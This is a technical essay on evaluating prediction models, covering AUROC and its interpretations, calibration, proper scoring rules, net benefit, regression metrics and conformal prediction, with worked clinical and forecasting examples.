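Let a false positive cost c and a false negative cost 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. The average loss is c times the share of all cases that are false positives plus 1 − c times the share that are false negatives. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that minimises this loss is c itself. Write R(c) for the loss at that threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give Hand's result as

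AUROC = 1 − E[R(c)]/(2π(1 − π)),

where the expectation treats c as if it were drawn from the model's own scores. A model that gives many patients a score near 0.2 is thus judged largely on how it performs when a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive. Nothing about the disease or its treatment enters into that choice.

Two invented, perfectly calibrated models for a condition with 50% prevalence show the consequence. One uses two scores and the other uses three.

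| | Two-score model | Three-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 12.5% for half the patients, 87.5% for the other half | 0% for a quarter, 50% for half, 100% for a quarter |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Values of c that AUROC averages over | 0.125 and 0.875 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Average loss over those values | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Loss when both errors cost the same (c = 0.5) | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Loss at a 10% threshold (c = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.025 |

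The two-score model makes half as many errors, so it is better when both kinds of error matter equally, while the three-score model is better for a doctor who uses a 10% threshold. Their AUROCs are equal because AUROC averages over a different distribution of c for each model. Hand would use the same distribution for every model, which someone would have to choose explicitly. If all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally likely, for instance, the average losses are 0.055 for the two-score model and 0.063 for the three-score model.

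Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the dependence on the model comes from Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Suppose instead that the tester sets the threshold at each case's score in turn, whatever the costs. For the original eight cases the numbers of correct decisions are then 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4, an average accuracy of 42/64 = 0.656. In general, this average is

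1/2 + 2π(1 − π)(AUROC − 1/2),

which is 0.656 here as well. No distribution in this calculation varies with the model, so the interpretation is coherent. The price is that it averages over thresholds that no informed user would choose, including one that flags everybody.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) propose a general rule that evaluators should first decide how users will set the threshold, given what they will know about costs and prevalence, and then compare the models' expected losses under that method. This seems the right way to settle the argument. AUROC means the same thing for every model when it is used to measure ranking, and Hand's objection doesn't apply to that use. Using it to measure the decisions that people will make with a model requires an assumption about thresholds, and neither of the two proposed assumptions is attractive. The difficulty disappears when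 one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere, because that model is at least as good at every cost.

Flores, Smith and colleagues proved a related result in 2025 that connects AUROC with label shift, a change in prevalence that leaves the mix of cases within each class the same. The result assumes that the model's scores are calibrated on test data reweighted so that half the cases are positive. Each case drawn at random from this balanced population has a score t, which sets the prevalence of a new population at 1 − t. The model's scores are adjusted to that prevalence with Bayes' rule, and every case with an adjusted score of at least 50% is flagged. AUROC equals the accuracy in these new populations, averaged over all such draws.

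The proof takes a few lines. Flagging adjusted scores of at least 50% is the same as flagging balanced scores of at least t, so the accuracy is

(1 − t) × sensitivity + t × specificity,

with both rates at threshold t. Because of calibration, a share t of the cases with score t are positive. The second term therefore averages specificity over thresholds at the positive cases, and the first averages sensitivity over thresholds at the negative cases. Each contributes half of AUROC. (The published theorem has an extra factor of 1/2, which must be a slip, since a perfect model would then have an AUROC of 0.5.)

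AUROC is a limited measure of robustness to changes in prevalence, because the model determines the prevalences over which accuracy is averaged. For the two-score model they are 12.5% and 87.5%, with an accuracy of 87.5% at each. For the three-score model they are 0%, 50% and 100%, with accuracies of 100%, 75% and 100%. Half of the three-score model's AUROC comes from populations in which everybody or nobody has the condition, where no test is needed. A hospital that expects a prevalence between 10% and 20% learns little from either average. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a range of prevalences that experts set in advance. Their theorem also requires calibrated scores and a correct adjustment for the new prevalence, which AUROC does not measure.

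### Rare events and a fixed false positive rate

Suppose a bank's fraud detector scores one million transactions a day, 100 of them fraudulent. At an FPR of 1%, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. If it also catches 90 of the frauds, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A team that can look into about 100 false alarms a day needs an FPR of 0.01%, so the bank will want to know the detector's sensitivity at that rate.

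AUROC barely reflects how many frauds a detector catches at a very low false positive rate (FPR). The part of the ROC plot to the left of an FPR of 0.01% can add at most 0.0001 to the area. For example, one fraud detector might catch 20% of frauds at an FPR of 0.01% and 99% at 1%, while a rival catches 60% at 0.01% and 94% at 5%. If straight lines join these points and the corners, the AUROCs are 0.99 and 0.96. A bank whose team can handle only the false alarms produced at an FPR of 0.01% should still buy the rival, which catches three times as many frauds at that rate. The critics of AUROC have a point here, but reporting the relevant part of the ROC curve solves the problem without AUPRC.

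Partial AUROC also tries to focus on the relevant part of the curve, by measuring the area only where sensitivity or specificity reaches some minimum. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues computed a partial area of 0.14 out of a possible 0.20 for sensitivities of at least 80%, which corresponds to an average specificity of about 70% in that range. They give the figure only as an illustration, because they reject the method. The threshold needed to reach a minimum such as 90% sensitivity depends on the model, and whether reaching it justifies the false alarms depends on specificity, prevalence and the consequences of errors. The partial area also lacks AUROC's simple pairwise meaning.

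This objection partly applies to sensitivity at a fixed FPR. If a hospital chooses a 5% FPR only because it feels acceptable, it hasn't weighed false alarms against missed cases. The bank's limit is different because it comes from the number of alarms its staff can check. For a fixed number of cases K, *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends precision or recall among the K highest scores. With very rare events, that is nearly the same as fixing the FPR. But if transactions double, a fixed threshold produces twice as many alarms, while a list of the top K stays the same length and its threshold rises.

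Measuring a low FPR takes many negative cases. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 legitimate transactions would produce one false alarm on average, and a tester who saw exactly one could not rule out a true rate of 0.05%. If a tester sees no false alarms among n independent negatives, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n, so showing that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. The threshold should be chosen on data separate from the test set. If the tester picks it on the test set to give exactly 0.01%, the reported FPR is 0.01% by construction and doesn't show how often the detector will raise false alarms on new transactions.

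### Confidence intervals for a curve

Van Calster and colleagues bootstrapped their intervals, taking the middle 95% of each measure's values over 1000 samples. The intervals were 0.89 to 0.93 for AUROC and 0.86 to 0.91 for AUPRC. If some patients contribute several scans, the tester should resample patients and keep each patient's scans together.

The same bootstrap samples can supply a band around the whole ROC curve. The tester draws a curve for each sample and marks the middle 95% of the sensitivities at every FPR. This band is pointwise, meaning that it is meant to contain the true sensitivity 95% of the time at any one FPR chosen in advance. It is less likely to contain the entire true curve, so a claim about the whole curve needs a wider, simultaneous band. The bootstrap is unreliable at the far left of the curve, because resampling cannot produce a negative case that scores higher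 than all those in the original data.

At a fixed threshold, both coordinates of the ROC point are uncertain. ADNEX's sensitivity at the 10% threshold is estimated from 434 malignant tumours and has an interval of roughly 93% to 97%. Its FPR is estimated from 460 benign tumours and has an interval of about 31% to 40%. To compare two models on the same patients, the tester should recalculate the difference between them in every bootstrap sample. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference, since the same patients tend to be difficult for both models.

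## Calibration and the cost of errors

The risks that ADNEX gave the 894 women in the validation study add up to about 353 cancers, but the women had 434, 23% more. The model's AUROC was 0.91, so it ranked the women well even though its probabilities were too low. The low estimates matter because doctors chose the 10% threshold assuming that an estimate of 10% means a 10% risk.

### Four levels of calibration

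A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires only that the average estimate equal the prevalence. Its simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E), which was 1.23 for ADNEX (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29). The calibration intercept expresses the error as a shift in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). ADNEX's intercept was 0.81, so its estimated odds were too low by a factor of about e^0.81 = 2.2. Correcting for this raises an estimate of 10% to 20%.

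Weak calibration also requires the right spread. The tester fits the logistic regression

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the estimate,

and b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, which is typical of overfitted models. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, estimates of 2% and 98% should have been 12.5% and 87.5%. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so its spread was about right.

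By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration, in which the event rate among patients with the same estimated risk equals that estimate. For example, 30% of patients with an estimate of 30% have the event. A model with a perfect calibration intercept and slope can still lack moderate calibration if its estimates are too high in some parts of the range and too low in others.

Strong calibration requires the estimates to be right for every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk for equal numbers of younger women, whose true risk is 10%, and older women, whose true risk is 30%. The model is moderately calibrated, but its estimates will be too low in a clinic that sees only the older women. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration practically unachievable, since the model would have to be fully correct. Testers can still draw separate calibration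 plots for important subgroups, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after menopause.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every woman in the ADNEX study a cancer risk of 48.5%, the prevalence in the study, would be moderately calibrated, because 48.5% of the women with that estimate had cancer. Flores and colleagues call this a "climatological forecast", a term from meteorology. The model would have an AUROC of 0.5, and no doctor could use it to decide who needs the bigger operation.

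### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, shows estimated probabilities on the horizontal axis and observed frequencies on the vertical axis. A moderately calibrated model follows the diagonal. Few patients share the same estimate, so the tester either groups patients with similar estimates or fits a smooth curve. ADNEX's curve lies above the diagonal across nearly the whole range, which means the model underestimated the risk there.

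Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the grouped plot to one number, the average gap between each bin's observed share and its mean estimate, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. Here is an invented example with 100 patients.

| Range of estimates | Patients | Mean estimate | Events | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 50 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 20 to 60% | 30 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
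| 60 to 100% | 20 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. This number does not show that the model's predictions were too low for the first 80 patients and too high for the other 20, which is why Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot.

Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose the first bin contains 25 patients with an estimate of 5%, seven of whom had the event, and 25 with an estimate of 15%, one of whom did. The model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but its errors partly cancel within the bin. Splitting the bin raises the ECE from 0.07 to 0.125. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. The paper also reports a test of an image classifier on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. With 15 bins, the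 measured calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem of making a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In a bin of 25 patients with a true risk of 16%, the observed share has a standard error of seven percentage points. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a model that used the true probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033 on datasets of 1000 cases, although its real calibration error was zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test as roughly nε²/√(2N), for n cases, N bins and a binned calibration error ε. Once the bins are fine enough to reveal the miscalibration, using four times as many bins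 halves the ratio.

The choice of bins doesn't always change the conclusion. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on models that label every pixel of an image, found that calibration methods ranked in the same order with 20 to 50 bins. Binning is a bigger problem when the estimates cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Three values accounted for at least 78% of each model's ratings, so most bins were nearly empty. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79% of those it rated 100. Their ratings still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.79. ADNEX also combined decent ranking with wrong probabilities, but these two models differed from it in being overconfident.

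### Brier score, log loss and proper measures

The Brier score and log loss respond to both ranking and calibration. With p as the estimate and y as the outcome, 1 or 0, they are

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

log loss = −average of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Lower values are better for both the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) and log loss, which differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a model estimates a 1% risk of malignancy for a tumour that is malignant, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If it estimates 0.01%, the squared error is still below 1, but the log loss is 9.2.

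A measure is proper if, on average, no other estimates score better than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if no others score even equally well. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. Take a patient whose true risk is 20%. If the model's estimate is q, the expected Brier score is

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q² = (q − 0.2)² + 0.16,

which is lowest at q = 0.2. Accuracy at a 10% threshold behaves differently.

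| Estimate for a patient with a true risk of 20% | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Chance of a correct label at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 20% (true) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 20% |

Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk exceeds 10%, and one patient's true risk is 20%. A model that estimates her risk correctly flags her, but flags for patients with this risk are wrong four times out of five. A model that estimates 5% doesn't flag her, so its accuracy is higher, even though the doctor would want to treat her. Accuracy is highest when a model flags only patients whose risk exceeds 50%.

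Van Calster and colleagues show this in the same simulation, where prevalence was 30%. They made a distorted copy of the true model by dividing every probability below 50% by ten and pushing the others close to 1. At the 10% threshold, the distorted model had an accuracy of 0.74 and the true model 0.41. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranked them correctly, at 0.18 for the true model and 0.23 for the distorted one.

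A small change to a formula can make it improper. If the Brier score used absolute errors instead of squared ones, the expected error for the patient with a 20% risk would be 0.2 + 0.6q, which is lowest when the estimate q is zero. ECE is not strictly proper, because with ideal bins and data, a model that gives everyone the prevalence has an expected error of zero, the same as a model that gives the true risks. Van Calster and colleagues list ECE as strictly proper, which contradicts their own definition. Flores and colleagues cite earlier critics who made the same objection to treating ECE as a proper scoring rule.

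The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. A model that predicts the prevalence π for everyone scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.01 at 1%, so a low score may only mean that the event is rare. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over that model. ADNEX's Brier score of 0.133 was 47% lower than the 0.25 from predicting the prevalence for everyone.

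The Brier score also averages over decisions that may never arise. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that it equals the area under a "Brier curve", which plots the cost-weighted loss at every threshold from 0 to 1. The invented two-score and three-score models from the discussion of Hand's objection have Brier scores of 0.109 and 0.125. The two-score model therefore has the better Brier score, although its loss at a 10% threshold is twice that of the three-score model.

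### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the value of decisions at a particular threshold. Let B be the benefit of the advanced operation for a woman with cancer, compared with leaving her without it, and let H be its harm to a woman whose tumour is benign. For a woman with risk t, the operation gains tB on average and loses (1 − t)H. The threshold is the risk at which the two are equal:

tB = (1 − t)H, so H/B = t/(1 − t).

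If doctors operate on everyone the model flags, the total gain is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. At t = 0.1, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive, so ADNEX's net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Operating on no one has a net benefit of zero. Operating on everyone would find all 434 cancers but also lead to 460 unnecessary operations, for a net benefit of 0.428. ADNEX improves on that by 0.014. Per 100 women, this is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers without any extra false alarms, or sparing 13 women an unnecessary operation without missing a cancer. The gain is modest for a model with an AUROC of 0.91 because operating on everyone was already a good policy, given that nearly half the women had cancer and a missed cancer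 counts nine times as much as a false alarm.

The threshold has to come from a judgement about harms and benefits. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) stresses that nobody can calculate the best threshold from the predictors and outcomes alone. A doctor who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and one who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5. Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important. For a calibrated model, that threshold equals the prevalence. In the ADNEX study it would be 49%, above every threshold the clinicians considered reasonable.

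Doctors disagree about the threshold, so researchers usually draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds alongside the two default policies. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Millard and colleagues warn against adding up net benefits from different thresholds, because net benefit always counts a true positive as 1, but a higher threshold may apply to a different treatment with a different benefit.

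Net benefit also depends on the hospital. The systematic review *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* pooled results at the 10% threshold and estimated an average net benefit of 0.28. For the version of ADNEX without the blood marker CA125, the 95% prediction interval for a new centre was 0.05 to 0.68. The reviewers estimated a 91% chance that this version would be useful in a random new centre.

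*Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (2026) trained models directly on a smoothed version of net benefit and found no consistent or substantial improvement over ordinary training on log loss. The gains were clearest with logistic regression, while more flexible models showed little or none.

### Expected cost

Expected cost starts from the same judgement about errors but uses it differently. If a false negative costs C_FN and a false positive costs C_FP,

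expected cost = C_FN × FN/n + C_FP × FP/n.

With costs of 9 for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, ADNEX's weighted errors at the 10% threshold total 344, as before, so its expected cost is 344/894 = 0.385. At the same threshold, the model with the lower expected cost always has the higher net benefit. Since TP/n is the prevalence minus FN/n, net benefit here is the prevalence minus one ninth of the expected cost, or 0.485 − 0.385/9 = 0.443.

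Net benefit uses the threshold implied by the costs, so it shows what happens if doctors trust the model's probabilities. Expected cost, as Van Calster and colleagues define it, uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost in the data, so it shows what a hospital could achieve by tuning the threshold on local data. For ADNEX that threshold is 6%, which gives a cost of 0.355. Only the order of the scores affects this minimum, so miscalibration that preserves this order does not change it.

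### What recalibration did to ADNEX

Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by fitting the logistic regression described above and replacing each estimate with the corrected one. This is essentially Platt scaling, a standard method in machine learning. The recalibration raised most of the estimates but kept the women in the same order.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
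| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss per woman | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Lowest expected cost (costs 9:1) | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Net benefit (10% threshold) | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy (10% threshold) | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy (10% threshold) | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| F1 (10% threshold) | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Kappa (10% threshold) | 0.592 | 0.392 |
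| MCC (10% threshold) | 0.625 | 0.480 |

The strictly proper measures improved, but most summary measures of classification became much worse. The Youden index also fell, and only the diagnostic odds ratio rose. The classification measures changed because higher estimates put 118 more women over the 10% threshold, of whom 13 had cancer and 105 did not. With 13 more correct labels and 105 more errors, accuracy fell by ten points. The doctors accept up to nine false alarms for each cancer found, so the increase is acceptable by their standard, at about eight per cancer.

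The example shows that a measure such as MCC can fall sharply while decisions get slightly better. It is weaker evidence that recalibration helps patients. The net benefit rose by only 0.0015, because 11% of the newly flagged women had cancer, just above the 10% risk at which operating and not operating are equally good. The researchers also fitted and tested the correction on the same women, which guaranteed an O:E ratio of exactly 1. Miscalibration would do more damage at a threshold where more women's risks lie well on the wrong side, and it can even make a model worse than a default policy.

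### Which measures to report

For models that support medical decisions, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things:

- the AUROC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical utility
- a plot of the estimated risks for patients with and without the event

The last of these shows, for instance, that most benign tumours in the ADNEX study had very low estimates, while those for malignant tumours were more spread out. Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models for appendicitis in children, found that AUROC is the dominant metric and that decision curves are rare.

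Simpler measures are reasonable when nobody knows the costs of errors. A company that publishes a general-purpose classifier cannot foresee every use of it, so any net benefit it reported would rest on an invented threshold. Sensitivity and specificity, or the counts of true and false positives and negatives, let each user apply their own costs. When false positives and false negatives are equally serious, the implied threshold is 50% and accuracy is a proper measure. Some systems return only a label, so there are no probabilities to calibrate. Others send a fixed number of cases to human reviewers, so only the ranking of cases matters.

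A user with one fixed threshold may not need a model's probabilities to be right everywhere. Flores and colleagues point out that it is enough for each case's true risk to be on the same side of the threshold as its predicted risk. In an extreme example from the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, one model divided all true probabilities under 10% by ten and pushed the rest close to 1. Its ECE was very poor, at 0.47, but at the 10% threshold it made the same decisions as the true model and had the same net benefit, 0.231. The model would therefore work as well as the true one for a hospital that used only that threshold, but it would badly mislead a doctor who preferred 20%.

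These are reasons to report error rates or counts at a stated threshold rather than F1 or MCC. The clinicians could name a range of thresholds for ADNEX, so a decision curve over that range is more informative than any of these metrics.

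## Metrics for regression and forecasting

A regression model outputs a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, so its errors differ in size. If the error e is the prediction minus the actual value y, the most common metrics are

mean absolute error (MAE) = average of |e|,

root mean square error (RMSE) = √(average of e²),

maximum error = largest |e|,

mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = average of |e|/|y|,

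R-squared (R²) = 1 − (average of e²)/(variance of y).

Suppose one model's absolute errors on five days are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 megawatts, and another's are 4 megawatts every day. Both have an MAE of 4 megawatts, but the first has an RMSE of 7.2 and the second an RMSE of 4, because squaring gives the error of 16 as much weight as 256 errors of 1. Their maximum errors are 16 and 4. A grid operator with 10 megawatts in reserve could cope with every error of the second model, but would run short on one day with the first if the large error was an underestimate.

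The maximum error matters for safety, but it depends on a single case, which may be a recording mistake. Adding test cases can raise the maximum but never lower it, so maxima from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

None of these metrics shows whether the predictions were too high or too low, but the mean of the signed errors shows this on average. *Comparison of various methods for validity evaluation of QSAR models*, which covers models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, notes that overprediction and underprediction have very different consequences when regulators assess toxicity.

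### The metric determines the best prediction

Suppose five patients have the same input data but stay in hospital for 1, 3, 3, 4 and 19 days. A model has to give all five the same prediction.

| Prediction | MAE | RMSE | Maximum error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.0 | 8.3 | 18 | 61% |
| 3 days (median) | 3.8 | 7.2 | 16 | 62% |
| 6 days (mean) | 5.2 | 6.6 | 13 | 164% |
| 10 days (midway between the extremes) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9 | 313% |

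Each of these predictions is the best possible on one metric. For a prediction q, the average squared error is the variance of the stays plus (mean − q)², so the mean minimises it. Raising q slightly reduces the absolute error for every patient who stays longer than q and increases it equally for every patient who stays less long, so the best q is the median, with half the patients on each side. MAPE divides each patient's absolute error by their actual stay. This gives the patient who stayed one day more weight than the other four combined, which is why MAPE favours low predictions.

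A hospital that wants to know how many beds it needs should use the mean length of stay. If five patients have a mean stay of 6 days and a median stay of 3, multiplying the mean by five gives the correct total of 30 bed-days, while multiplying the median by five gives 15. The median is a better answer for a patient who asks how long people usually stay.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading a metric can be when it doesn't match the quantity being predicted. In a simulation of a volatile asset over 100,000 days, a "statistician" who knew the process predicted the true mean each day, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about 18 times lower. The statistician could have reached an MAE of 0.86 by predicting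 the median instead. Gneiting concludes that testers should either announce the metric in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and use a metric that is lowest when forecasters predict that quantity. Firms often do neither, and in three of the four business surveys listed in the paper, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error.

### R-squared depends on the population

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) recommend R² as the standard metric for regression in every field in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*. An RMSE of 0.7 may be excellent or terrible, depending on the scale of the target. An R² of 1 always means perfect predictions, 0 means the model does no better than predicting the mean of the test cases every time, and a negative value means it does worse than that. They add that R² can be used to compare a study that measures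 depression from 0 to 100 with one that measures it from 0 to 10.

This works for a change of units, which multiplies the squared error and the variance by the same factor, but not for a change of population. Suppose a model estimates people's ages with a mean squared error of 4, so it is typically off by about two years. Among adults whose ages have a variance of 100, R² is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. Among students whose ages have a variance of 8, it is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50, although the predictions are just as close. A tester who looked only at R² would think the model had failed on the students. The tester could also miss a real increase in error, because R² stays at 0.96 if the squared error and the variance both increase tenfold.

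On a single test set the variance of the target is fixed, so R² and RMSE always rank models in the same order. Reporting the RMSE together with the standard deviation of the target lets readers calculate R² and compare errors between populations.

Correlation between predicted and actual values, which ISO/IEC list as a robustness metric alongside RMSE and maximum error, is even weaker. If every age estimate were exactly ten years too high, the correlation would still be 1.

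### Predicting a range or a distribution

A grid operator may want to know the level that demand will exceed on only one day in ten. This is the 0.9 quantile of demand. The metric for a predicted quantile q at level γ is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss:

γ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − γ)(q − y) otherwise.

At γ = 0.9, a prediction that is 10 megawatts too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 megawatts too high has a loss of 1. Raising the prediction q slightly therefore reduces the loss on a day when the actual value is above q by nine times as much as it increases the loss on a day when the value is below q. These effects balance, and the average loss is lowest, when the actual value is above q on one day in ten. At γ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction is the median.

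The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles form a 90% prediction interval. Its coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside it. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 200 days and 172 of them contain the actual demand, for a coverage of 86%. If the days are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, so chance might explain the shortfall. But if the intervals covered 144 of the 150 mild days (96%) and only 28 of the 50 cold days (56%), chance cannot explain the result for cold days, which are also when a shortage does the most harm.

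A model can achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. An interval from zero to the country's entire generating capacity, for example, would always contain the demand. Testers should therefore also report the average width and, among models with adequate coverage, prefer those with narrower intervals.

Some models predict a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares it with the single value that occurred:

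CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz,

where F(z) is the predicted probability of a value of at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual value was at most z and 0 if not. At each z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "at most z", so CRPS is a proper score too. Weather centres usually express a distribution as an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts. The CRPS is then the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two randomly drawn members.

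For example, an ensemble forecast might have two members, 20°C and 24°C. If the temperature turns out to be 22°C, the members are off by 2 degrees on average. Two random draws from the ensemble (which may pick the same member twice) also differ by 2 degrees on average. The CRPS subtracts half of this difference from the average error, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. It is also 1 if the temperature is 20°C or 24°C. For a single forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 20°C would score 0 if the temperature is 20°C, 2 if it is 22°C and 4 if it is 24°C.

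### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the common "split" version. For 90% intervals, it works as follows:

1. Set aside some cases that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
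2. Calculate the model's absolute error on each one and sort the errors.
3. Take the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
4. For a new case, predict f(x) plus or minus that error.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new case is like the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of theirs. In general, with n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even for a terrible model, but its intervals will be too wide to be useful.

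The guaranteed coverage is an average over all cases. If a quarter of days are cold, a model could cover 96% of mild days and only 72% of cold ones and still meet a 90% target. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can in general guarantee exact coverage for each particular input. A partial remedy is to predict quantiles and then widen or narrow them by a conformal correction, so that intervals are longer where the model is less certain.

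"Like the others" stands for exchangeability, the assumption that the joint distribution of the cases would be the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but cases from before and after a change in conditions usually aren't. Conformal prediction is often called distribution-free because it works for data of any distribution, but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns against confusing this with robustness to distribution shift. If a model's errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles after calibration, the coverage of its 90% intervals falls to 59%.

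### Coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how far coverage fell in eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. These are classification tasks, so the output is a set of classes instead of an interval, but the guarantee is the same, and the set should contain the right class 90% of the time. The gradient-boosting models learned from data before February 2020. Lee calibrated the sets on half of the data from February to July 2020, checked them on the other half and tested them on data from after July 2020. The figures are averages over 50 runs with different random seeds.

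| Task | Classes | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

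Coverage before July was a poor predictor of how far it would later fall. Payment terms and shipping point started with almost the same coverage, but one fell by 77 points and the other by 18. Three standard methods for detecting distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of their signal barely correlated with the loss of coverage. In the tasks that failed badly, the prediction sets became smaller, so the model would have looked more certain to users.

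Lee attributes the worst failures to models that depended heavily on one feature. For shipping condition and sales group, that feature was the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the test data. New documents get new numbers in any year, so part of the problem was probably a poor choice of feature. The pandemic also seems to have mattered, because the drop in coverage was 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the exercise within 2018 and 2019.

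Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the prediction sets as new answers arrive, raised coverage in the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 points, but it also made the sets much larger. For sales group, they contained 74% to 89% of the 459 classes, too many to be of much use as a prediction.

### Errors in the tail

A model can have a low average error and still do badly in dangerous cases, because those cases are rare. If a model's forecasts of electricity demand are off by 1% on 355 days of the year and by 15% on the ten coldest, its average error is 1.4%. A model that is off by 2% every day has a higher average error but is much safer to rely on in winter.

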